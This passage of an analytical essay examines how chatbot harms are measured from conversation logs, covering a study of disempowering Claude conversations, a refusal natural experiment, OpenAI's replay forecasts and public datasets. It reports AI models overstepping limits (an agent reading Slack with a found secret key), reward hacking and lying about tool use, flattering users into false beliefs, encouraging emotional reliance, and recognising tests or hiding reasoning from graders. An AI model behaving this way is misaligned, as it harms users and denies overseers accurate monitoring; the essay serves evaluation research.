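Sharma and colleagues tested the labels for distortion that had actually happened even less. They adjusted the instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of real examples. They argue that a grader prone to false flags would have produced many obvious ones when they searched for those examples. But the 0.018% for distorted actions is only about 270 conversations. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1% of the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential, about 130 of those 270, or nearly half, would be false cases.

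The group descriptions showed one clear labelling error. The label for treating Claude as an authority was meant for users who deferred to it, but in the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations, users made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Some flagged conversations only had code comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes and that the group descriptions didn't always match the conversations. They say their results give a broad picture and warn against treating them as high-precision estimates. They also expect rates to differ between companies, because models behave differently and attract different users.

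### Topic

The researchers found the biggest differences when they added the topic of each conversation. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions. The rate was about 5% for society and culture, and also for health and wellness. In software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%.

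The counts above imply an overall rate between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on how many conversations had more than one kind of distortion. The rate for relationships is between four and nine times that average. This difference is useful for planning an audit, since 500 random conversations about relationships should contain about 40 cases, compared with fewer than five in 500 about software.

Part of the difference comes from the definitions. The lowest level of action distortion includes help with technical tasks, so someone who lets Claude make every decision about a computer program can be rated "none", while doing the same with a marriage would count as severe. This is reasonable in a study of personal values, but the low figure for software doesn't mean that programmers keep control of their work.

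The screen may also have widened the gap by discarding conversations that looked technical. For example, it could have discarded one in which a user discussed code for an hour while Claude encouraged a belief that the program was conscious. But the screen would have had to miss at least seven out of eight cases in software to account for the whole gap, a far higher share than it missed in the test. These problems are probably concentrated in personal conversations, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

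### Vulnerability and attachment

The potential for distortion generally rose with the severity of each amplifying factor, most clearly with vulnerability and dependence. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs that distortion had actually happened also became more common as each factor increased, most strongly for attachment and for treating Claude as an authority.

Some users with severe attachment treated Claude as a spouse, with a name and an anniversary, and kept documents meant to preserve its personality between conversations. Among all users with moderate or severe attachment, Claude's most common role was as a substitute for a therapist.

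These associations are harder to interpret than the link between health and race in the hospital study, where Obermeyer and colleagues obtained their health data from outside the algorithm. Sharma and colleagues had one model infer both the amplifying factors and the distortions from the same transcript. Emotional language may lead that model to rate a conversation too highly on several scales at once, which would create an association or make a real one look stronger.

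Some of the definitions also overlap. "You know better than me" is an example of treating Claude as an authority, and "I only trust your ethical guidance" is an example of value judgement distortion, but a user who says either is likely to be rated highly on both scales. When two labels partly describe the same thing, an association between them is little evidence that one leads to the other.

The order of events is also unclear. A lonely user may seek agreement from Claude, or an hour of agreement may make a user more attached. To separate these possibilities, researchers could label vulnerability using only the user's first message and then examine Claude's later replies. This would at least ensure the supposed cause came first, but it would miss anyone who revealed a crisis later.

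Some high ratings may describe good care. Sharma and colleagues say that immediate safety should take precedence over empowerment when someone is in acute danger. A reply that firmly tells a suicidal person to call for help immediately makes a decision for them in some sense, and a grader might count it as action distortion. Researchers would need a separate label for appropriate crisis advice to see how often this happens.

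### Signs of regret

Users' later messages in a conversation sometimes showed the consequences of Claude's advice. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or suggested. Many regretted it immediately, writing that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Some described arguments or rejection afterwards.

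Regret was much less useful for finding distorted beliefs. In another group of about 50 conversations, users had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories or similar beliefs, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most still held the beliefs, and several thanked Claude. A search for regret would miss nearly all of these conversations, so the researchers also looked for statements of belief and actions based on those beliefs.

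The published rates imply that signs of distorted belief appeared in about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. Signs of distorted action appeared in about one in 50 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. Distorted beliefs are easier to see in the logs, so these rates don't show that bad beliefs are five times as likely to take hold as bad actions. A person can adopt a belief while still talking to Claude, but someone who sends someone else a message has to return to the same conversation before their regret can appear in the log.

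### User ratings

Most conversations have no rating, so Sharma and colleagues used a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was similar across topics.

The results differed when there were signs that distortion had actually happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave positive ratings more often than average, while those whose actions or value judgements had been distorted did so far less often. This makes sense if people dislike a distortion only once they notice it. The evidence on value judgements is weaker because the researchers had found no genuine example to test that label on.

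A company that trained its chatbot to earn more thumbs up could therefore repeat the mistake of the hospital algorithm, which used cost as a convenient measure of need and so understated the needs of Black patients. A thumbs-up is also convenient to measure, but users can give one to a reply that confirms a delusion.

However, the ratings come only from people who chose to give them, so two kinds of conversation can have different ratings even when users are equally pleased with both. Suppose 60% of users are pleased with ordinary conversations and 60% with emotional ones. If 1% of both pleased and displeased users rate the ordinary conversations, 60% of those ratings will be positive. If 3% of pleased users and 1% of displeased users rate the emotional ones, 82% of those ratings will be positive.

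Sharma and colleagues add that a rating applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Someone might give a thumbs-up because Claude listened patiently, despite disliking its verdict on their partner. The findings show that users who rate conversations don't reliably give lower ratings to those with distortion, but they don't show that people prefer distortion.

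In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model favours disempowering replies. Developers often train chatbots with such a model, which predicts which of several replies people would like best. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to invite distortion and kept the 360 most likely to produce it. They then generated 32 replies to each and used a preference model to choose among growing numbers of them. On these prompts, choosing from more replies neither increased nor reduced the share of disempowering ones by much.

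### Change over time

The researchers also used rated conversations to study trends, because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. They sampled by month from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. Signs of actual distortion also became more common that summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

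Personal topics became more common over the same period, which alone could raise the overall rate. But joining topic to the labels shows that the rate also rose within the high-risk topics, so a change in topics can't explain the whole trend.

Several other explanations for the increase remain. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rise continued gradually over several months, and a change caused only by new models would probably have been more sudden. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Vulnerability became more common in the ratings data, though Sharma and colleagues doubt that people in general became that much more vulnerable in a year.

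Better models could even raise the share of rated conversations with potential for distortion, by giving people fewer ordinary reasons to complain. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 400 concern simple failures such as broken code and 30 have potential for distortion, a rate of 3%. If an improved model halves the simple failures and nothing else changes, users will rate 800 conversations, and the same 30 will make up 3.75%. The chart will show this as a 25% increase.

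The screen kept 21.6% of rated conversations as potentially relevant, compared with 7.4% of the random sample, which is more evidence that rated conversations are unusual. A trend in rated conversations is a reason to investigate, but it can't establish that Claude's ordinary conversations became more harmful.

### Confounding by topic, users and model

Two variables can be associated because a third affects both, which statisticians call confounding. Topic is an obvious danger when comparing chatbot models. These invented figures describe two models that people use only for relationships and software:

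| | Old model | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of conversations about relationships | 10% | 30% |
| Harm in conversations about relationships | 8% | 6% |
| Harm in conversations about software | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Harm in all conversations | 1.25% | 2.08% |

The new model is safer on both topics but looks much worse overall, because people use it more often to discuss relationships. To make a fair comparison, a researcher can apply the new model's two rates to the old mix of topics. This gives 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 0.4%, or 0.96%, which is lower than the old model's 1.25%.

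Differences between users can mislead in the same way, even within a topic. If people in crisis prefer one model because it writes more warmly, severe vulnerability will be more common in its conversations from the start. In the week that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of conversations, Haiku 4.5 about 22% and Opus 4.5 about 13%. A comparison of these models' rates would also reflect differences between their users.

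When a company switches all users from one model to another, users' choice of model is less of a problem, but any ordinary change in use between the two periods can look like an effect of the model. Releasing the new model to a random half of users for a few weeks helps, because the two groups will then differ only by chance.

Adjusting for more variables doesn't always help. Suppose a warmer model makes users more attached, and attached users are more likely to accept its false claims. If a researcher compares only users with the same level of attachment, the comparison will miss part of the harm the model caused. Researchers should generally adjust for variables that were fixed before the model replied, such as the user's first message.

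### Random refusals as a natural experiment

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) uses this randomness to estimate whether a refusal makes people stop writing. Losing users this way is bad for the operator, and arguably for the user, though refusing can still be right. The method matters here because it is meant to separate the effect of a reply from that of the request, using only stored conversations.

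Simply comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer would overstate the effect of refusals, because chatbots tend to refuse risky requests, and people who make risky requests are less likely to continue even when they get an answer. Users of Koala-13b, a small open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the difference shrank to 3.1 points, and the interval included zero.

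Kireyev used two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and studied only requests that a moderation tool had given at least a small risk score. A language model labelled whether the first reply was a refusal. The outcome was whether the user sent another message. To compare like with like, Kireyev described each request by its risk score and an embedding of its text, and trained one model to predict the chance of a refusal, e, and another to predict the chance that the user would have continued after an answer, m. The estimated effect is

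(1/R) × [sum of (Y - m) over refused requests - sum of (Y - m) × e/(1 - e) over answered requests]

where R is the number of refused requests, and Y is 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not. The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects for errors in that prediction, giving most weight to answered requests that the chatbot would usually have refused.

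One request, for an invented episode based on the film *Encanto*, appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot refused nine times and answered once. In one of the refused conversations, the predicted chance of the user continuing after an answer was 29%, but the user left, so that conversation contributes -0.29 to the first sum. The user who received an answer also left, despite a predicted chance of 37%. This suggests the predictions were too high, so the second sum adds 0.37 back.

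Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of a model and a collection. In seven of them, refusals made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect.

The method assumes that nothing other than the text and risk score of the request affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user continues. It also assumes that every kind of request in the comparison has some chance of each response, that one conversation does not influence another, and that all refusals are similar enough to treat as one thing.

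The first assumption is convincing when two requests are identical, because the replies then differ only by chance. But many matched requests are only similar. In one pair, the first request was for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours, and the second was for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house. A chatbot might refuse the second request more often, and the people who make it might also behave differently.

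Kireyev calculated how strongly a hidden difference would have to affect refusals to overturn each result. In six of the 13 combinations, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. However, three of those six meet that threshold only when the requests are matched by risk score alone, a method that paired a request for code to "destroy world" with a medical exam question about a facial nerve. Two of those three also show no clear effect in the main analysis, so the result is strong evidence for only some of the models.

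Requiring both responses to be possible excludes some of the most interesting cases. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, often so predictably that there were few comparable answers, so the estimate was too imprecise to use. A chatbot that always confirmed a certain delusion would cause the same problem, because the log would have no conversations where it disagreed.

Conversations by the same person can also affect each other. In the three largest datasets, both conversations in about four-fifths of the matched pairs came from the same internet address. Someone who receives a refusal may open a new chat and try again, which the method counts as leaving. Kireyev says the estimates concern single conversations and don't show whether people stopped using the product. Continuing after a refusal isn't a sign of satisfaction, since 78% of the non-empty messages that followed repeated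 the request or tried to get around the refusal.

With one version of GPT-3.5, users seemed 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal. The interval was 6.0 to 10.3 points if every conversation was independent, but it widened to -5.9 to 22.2 once Kireyev allowed for repeated use by the same people. Many of these users had sent an empty message after a refusal, which made the chatbot generate another reply, often giving them what they had asked for.

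Kireyev also compared the same version of GPT-4o on two samples of WildChat users. Refusals led to a drop of 7.6 points among ordinary users and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests, which he takes as evidence that the effect depends partly on the users. That is plausible, but the difference of 4.7 points has a 95% interval of roughly -0.5 to 9.9 if the samples are independent, so it could be due to chance. The apparent decline in the effect across three versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 to 9.8 points, could also be due to chance, and those versions served different users at different times.

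Changes over time within each model version had little effect on the results. One version of GPT-4 Turbo refused three times the share of requests in March 2024 that it had in November 2023, but adding the date to the analysis changed the results for the largest datasets by at most 0.13 points. Kireyev could check this because WildChat records the date and the exact model version. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no dates or user identifiers, and it doesn't record the randomness setting for replies, which users could change.

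Researchers could in principle apply the method to other features of a reply that vary by chance, including whether Claude agrees with a questionable belief. It would work best for common opening messages, such as "Is my boyfriend cheating on me?", where some replies reassure the user and others urge caution. But Kireyev's design covers only the first reply. The severe cases that Sharma and colleagues describe often developed over dozens of messages full of personal details, and two such conversations are rarely similar enough to compare.

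## Replaying logged conversations to forecast a new model's failures

Kireyev had to look for near-identical requests to estimate what users would have done after a different answer, but a developer with an unreleased model can generate that answer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes how the company replays old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

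### From an old conversation to a checked forecast

Williams and colleagues, who tested the method, choose user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, under conditions as close to ChatGPT's as possible.

An automated audit searches the replayed replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers haven't listed. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, then freeze the grader instructions for every kind. For each kind, they use the share of replayed replies that the grader flags as the forecast of the new model's rate in real use. After release, the same graders label real replies, and the researchers compare the observed rate with the forecast.

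Using the same graders for the forecast and the later result makes the comparison fair, but it only tests whether replay predicts the number of flags. False flags can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 harmless replies, and a new model raises the true rate of a harm from 5 to 15 per 100,000. The flagged rate rises only from 55 to 65, so a forecast of no change would be just 15% too low, even though the true rate tripled.

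The 1.3 million conversations in the test came from four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate speech or unsafe help with self-harm, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, but the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates.

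### Predicting rises and falls

For nine of the content categories, Williams and colleagues could compare replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had provoked earlier models into misbehaving. They checked whether each method had correctly predicted the direction in which the rate would change for each category in three releases, which gave 27 comparisons.

| Real change in the rate | Comparisons | Replay right | Provoking prompts right |
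|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Replay did better only on the larger changes. These changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, and some of the smaller ones may be noise that no method could predict.

In five of the 13 larger changes, replay was right and the provoking prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favour replay by chance one time in 32. However, three of the five concern extremism, where no model had failed a single provoking prompt, so the scores tied at zero and the tie counted as a wrong prediction. A test that every model passes can't be used to predict a rise, so this is a real weakness, but only of the extremism prompts. Without extremism, replay was right in nine cases out of ten and the provoking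 prompts in seven.

Both methods missed the rise in disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The real rate went from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies, while replay predicted a fall of about a third.

### Predicting the rate itself

Replay also predicts a rate that the researchers can compare with the real one. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so for a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the real rate would typically be about 15 or 6.7. Across the 60 forecasts, which covered 20 categories in each of three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

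Much of that correlation arises because some categories are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for simply assuming that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. These are seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
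|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, and the rate rose.

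Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the assumption of unchanged rates. They scored each forecast by

-[K ln p + (N - K) ln(1 - p)] / N

where p is the forecast, N is the number of real replies examined and K is the number flagged. A forecast scores badly, with a high number, if it made the observed count unlikely. Replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse.

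To test the difference, they considered every way of swapping the two methods' scores within categories, about a million combinations. If neither method is better, each combination is equally likely. Replay did at least as well in 66% of them as in the actual results (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the hypothesis.

This scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of 2.5, but it worsened replay's score about 40 times as much as the forecast for extremism, which was wrong by a factor of 3.5. A developer who cares more about rare, serious failures might reasonably prefer another rule.

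Williams and colleagues also point out that replay had a smaller error than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with three of the other nine. But dividing the categories this way automatically favours replay where rates changed, because the no-change assumption's error is the size of the change. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change. Still, replay can warn that a failure is about to become more common, which the no-change assumption can't do.

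### Revisions and corrections

The second registered hypothesis was that replay would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than the provoking prompts would. Those prompts don't produce a rate directly, so Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to the test scores and real rates of the three earlier models, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line. For example, GPT-5.4 passed every provoking prompt about non-violent crime, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

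The evidence for both hypotheses changed as the researchers revised their work:

| Version | Categories where replay beat unchanged rates | p | Categories where replay beat provoking prompts | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, after release | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

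The researchers made the April forecasts after improving the replay system. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the real rates that the forecasts would be tested against.

Williams and colleagues found two errors after seeing the results. One had made the provoking prompts look worse than they were. The other, a copying mistake, had put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse. Correcting both weakened the case for replay. The final p-value for the comparison with provoking prompts is still just below the customary 0.05, but they say it shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they had made before the release supported neither hypothesis.

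### Calculator hacking

The best evidence that replay can reveal an unknown failure comes from calculator hacking. For example, when a user asked for the total of a bill, the model would enter the sum in its browser tool and present this as a search. OpenAI classes this behaviour as reward hacking, or earning credit in training without doing what the developers intended.

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, and their automated audit of the replies detected the behaviour, so the same audit would have caught it before release. The result also shows that replay can reveal a failure absent from the old log, because the new model writes its own replies to the users' old questions. However, the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit.

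The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behaviour. The real rate was about 21 times the forecast. Replay predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled. A developer who trusted the forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

### Error from the replay and error from changed use

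A forecast can fail because the replay differs from real use of the model, or because people's conversations change. Williams and colleagues separated the two after GPT-5.4's release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let R be its real rate of some misbehaviour, A its rate when it replays its own conversations, and B its rate when it replays GPT-5.2's, which is the forecast. Then

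B/R = (A/R) × (B/A)

A/R is the error from the replay environment, because the model and the conversations are the same and only the surrounding system differs. B/A is the error from using the old model's conversations. It includes changes in what users ask and the effect of earlier replies in each conversation, which a different model wrote.

With a perfect replay environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore have lowered the rate at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because the replays used a different system for generating replies from the one ChatGPT uses, a problem they say they have since fixed. If they are right, this is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a replay environment but can't stop users from changing their habits.

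The two errors can also cancel. If the environment halves the rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will look perfect but may fail badly next time. That is a good reason to publish both errors instead of only the total.

A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5. Its safety report for the model, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), called the forecasts experimental and warned of "significant biases". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw a mix of worse and much better results for dishonesty, but thought they roughly balanced out when compared with the older model's replayed rates.

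Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) based its predictions on a comparison of replays with the old and new models. If the replay environment halves both models' measured rates, the ratio between them is still correct. But the environment may not distort both rates equally, especially when the new model has learned a different way of using a tool. The median environment error had fallen to a factor of 1.2.

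OpenAI used the comparison to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average. It expected sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad replies about mental health to fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI used a significance level of 10% and didn't correct for the number of categories, so either predicted change could be due to chance.

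OpenAI also couldn't check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use, because it had changed the replay system too much to compare them with the new measurements. Improving the system is worthwhile, but a developer that wants a track record has to keep the old version running long enough to score that version's forecasts.

### How often models recognise a test

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI notes that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Replay should reduce the problem because the messages come from real users.

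Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They searched the reasoning the model wrote before replying for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also searched that reasoning for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

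| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

The replayed conversations are close to the real ones on all three measures and very far from the tests. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled as tests were mostly from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

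The first column measures how much a finished transcript looks like a test, not whether the model suspected a test while replying. GPT-5.2 recognised the tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The similar rates for real and replayed chats are unsurprising, because the user's words are identical. An agent has many more chances to notice something odd, because a replay must also imitate the results of its tools.

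### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on conditions at that moment. By the time the conversation is replayed, files have changed, servers have moved, and a request that originally failed might succeed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would produce real results, but the model might leak secrets or delete data during the test.

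Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, all with a complete record of the code at the time. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 replayed the final turn of each task, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools.

A simulator with no other information has to guess what a file contains, so the researchers gave it four aids. It could look at the original run, so a command that also appeared there got the same result, including any temporary failure. It had a copy of the code from the right date and could run commands there that didn't need the network. It could search a database of past tool calls and their results, and it could read from network services without changing them.

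To test how realistic the simulations were, a version of GPT-5.4 was shown the real and the simulated ending of the same task and asked to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The improvement is large, but the researchers had spent eight rounds adjusting the prompts of both the simulator and the judge, and a stronger judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

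OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were only just within the error bars of the real rates. OpenAI then used the replay to predict that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. According to OpenAI, nearly all of the misaligned behaviour was minor. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, or started changing code when the user had only asked a question. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached 4.

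OpenAI also tested whether its grader could detect kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe. It removed each known category from the instructions in turn and ran the grader again on known severity-3 cases. The grader still rated 95% of them at severity 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. At the time, people mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they might have missed more than half of the serious cases that the instructions didn't cover.

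OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

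The grader judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in the same report that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the reduction in flags could therefore come from Astra leaving misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after every task where either model showed such awareness was removed. This is some reassurance, but the filtering can't remove tasks where a model recognised the test without writing that it had. The publication Transformer points out that Astra's true rate of awareness may be higher because it puts less of its thinking into words.

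The tool simulation may be partly responsible. A judge picked Astra's replayed run as the real one 42.6% of the time, so the replays were still somewhat recognisable. OpenAI considers this figure more informative about test awareness than the comparison with the original work. OpenAI also found nearly identical rates of metagaming in real and replayed coding tasks.

### What a single new reply cannot reveal

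Replay ends after one reply, so the user never responds to it. If a new model is warmer than the old one, people may come back more often, confide more and gradually stop seeing friends, but a replay can't capture this. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. But their graders label only the final reply, so better forecasts of those labels would be little evidence about harm that builds up over weeks. The new model encouraged emotional reliance at three times the forecast rate, although the published figures don't show whether longer relationships with it contributed.

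Agents that work for days have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in internal use that earlier tests had missed, including sequences of actions that were unacceptable even though each step looked harmless.

Replay also can't cover uses that don't exist yet. If a new model is the first that can make phone calls, the old log contains no requests to make one. The forecasts are therefore more reliable for a modest update to a familiar product than for a release that gives people new things to do.

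OpenAI says that its experiments also couldn't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on adversarial tests for these rarer failures.

Finally, some dishonesty is visible only in the model's reasoning. A false statement looks the same in a reply whether it was a mistake or deliberate, so the graders for misaligned conduct use the reasoning to tell the difference. Williams and colleagues warn that if future models reason less openly, graders may miss this kind of deception in both replayed and real conversations. The forecast would then match the rate measured after release, but both would be too low.

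## Using public conversation logs when private ones are closed

A developer can replay its own users' conversations. Outsiders seldom have access to those, so they have to work with conversations that people agreed to publish or donate. How researchers recruited those people strongly affects which harms appear.

### WildChat and the people who used it

In April 2023, researchers at Cornell University and the Allen Institute for AI put two free chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to consent twice, on separate screens, to the researchers collecting and publishing their conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting collection of about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses over a little more than a year.

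Each record contains the text, the time, the model version, the user's country and state, a scrambled IP address and some browser details. Kireyev also found the model's randomness settings in a later release.

Zhao and colleagues think most users had some connection with the IT community, because the chatbots ran on Hugging Face. Links on Reddit forums brought in others. Free, anonymous access may also have attracted requests that people wouldn't make from their own accounts. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Trust No Bot* that some people used WildChat to hide what they were doing or to avoid being banned by OpenAI.

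This guess about motives is consistent with the contents. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, violent and hateful text, among other things, on several collections.

| Collection | How conversations got into it | Users' messages flagged |
|---|---|---:|
| ShareGPT | Users picked conversations to share | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors tried out models on a free website | 3.08% |
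| WildChat | Visitors got free, anonymous access to GPT models | 6.05% |

The tool flagged messages 38 times as often in WildChat as in ShareGPT. Someone with only one of these collections could therefore badly misjudge how often people send such messages. None of the three collections gives the rate for ordinary ChatGPT use.

About 89% of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual, while the moderation tool flagged self-harm in only 0.05% of users' messages. WildChat therefore has many examples of models responding to erotic requests and far fewer of models responding to suicidal users.

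A small number of people also account for much of the unusual material. One prompt for getting around the model's safety training, known as "Narotica", appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that story writing was the most common task in a random sample of conversations, but that requests for explanations were more common when they took only one conversation from each address.

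### Automated prompts in WildChat-4.8M

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in its daily traffic towards the end of that period, caused by many prompts that used identical templates for tasks such as translation. People were apparently using scripts to send prompts to the free chatbot as if it were an API.

Such scripts can change a measured rate of harm even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose people have 50,000 conversations in a month and 50 are harmful, a rate of 0.1%. If a script adds 150,000 harmless translations, the rate falls to 0.025%. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of this problem by using only conversations from before September 2024.

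Even the earlier conversations differ from typical use. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among the least active WildChat users, compared with 3.5% among the least active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. For programming, the shares were 14.5% and 5.1%. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

WildChat-4.8M also has two versions. The public one leaves out conversations that a moderation tool flagged, and researchers must apply for access to the full one. Kireyev used the full version because most of the requests he needed were among the flagged conversations. Counting harms in the public version will miss many of the worst cases, so researchers need to state which version they used when they publish a rate.

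### LMSYS-Chat-1M

The other large public collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains a million conversations with 25 models, gathered between April and August 2023 from a website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. Most were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and the most common subjects were coding and software. Some groups of near-identical prompts probably came from scripts.

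Each record has a conversation number, the model's name, the text, the language and the moderation tool's output. The researchers counted 210,479 IP addresses but didn't release user identifiers or dates.

The missing identifiers make some striking differences impossible to interpret. These figures are for four of the models:

| Model | Conversations | Share in which the tool flagged a user's message |
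|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% |

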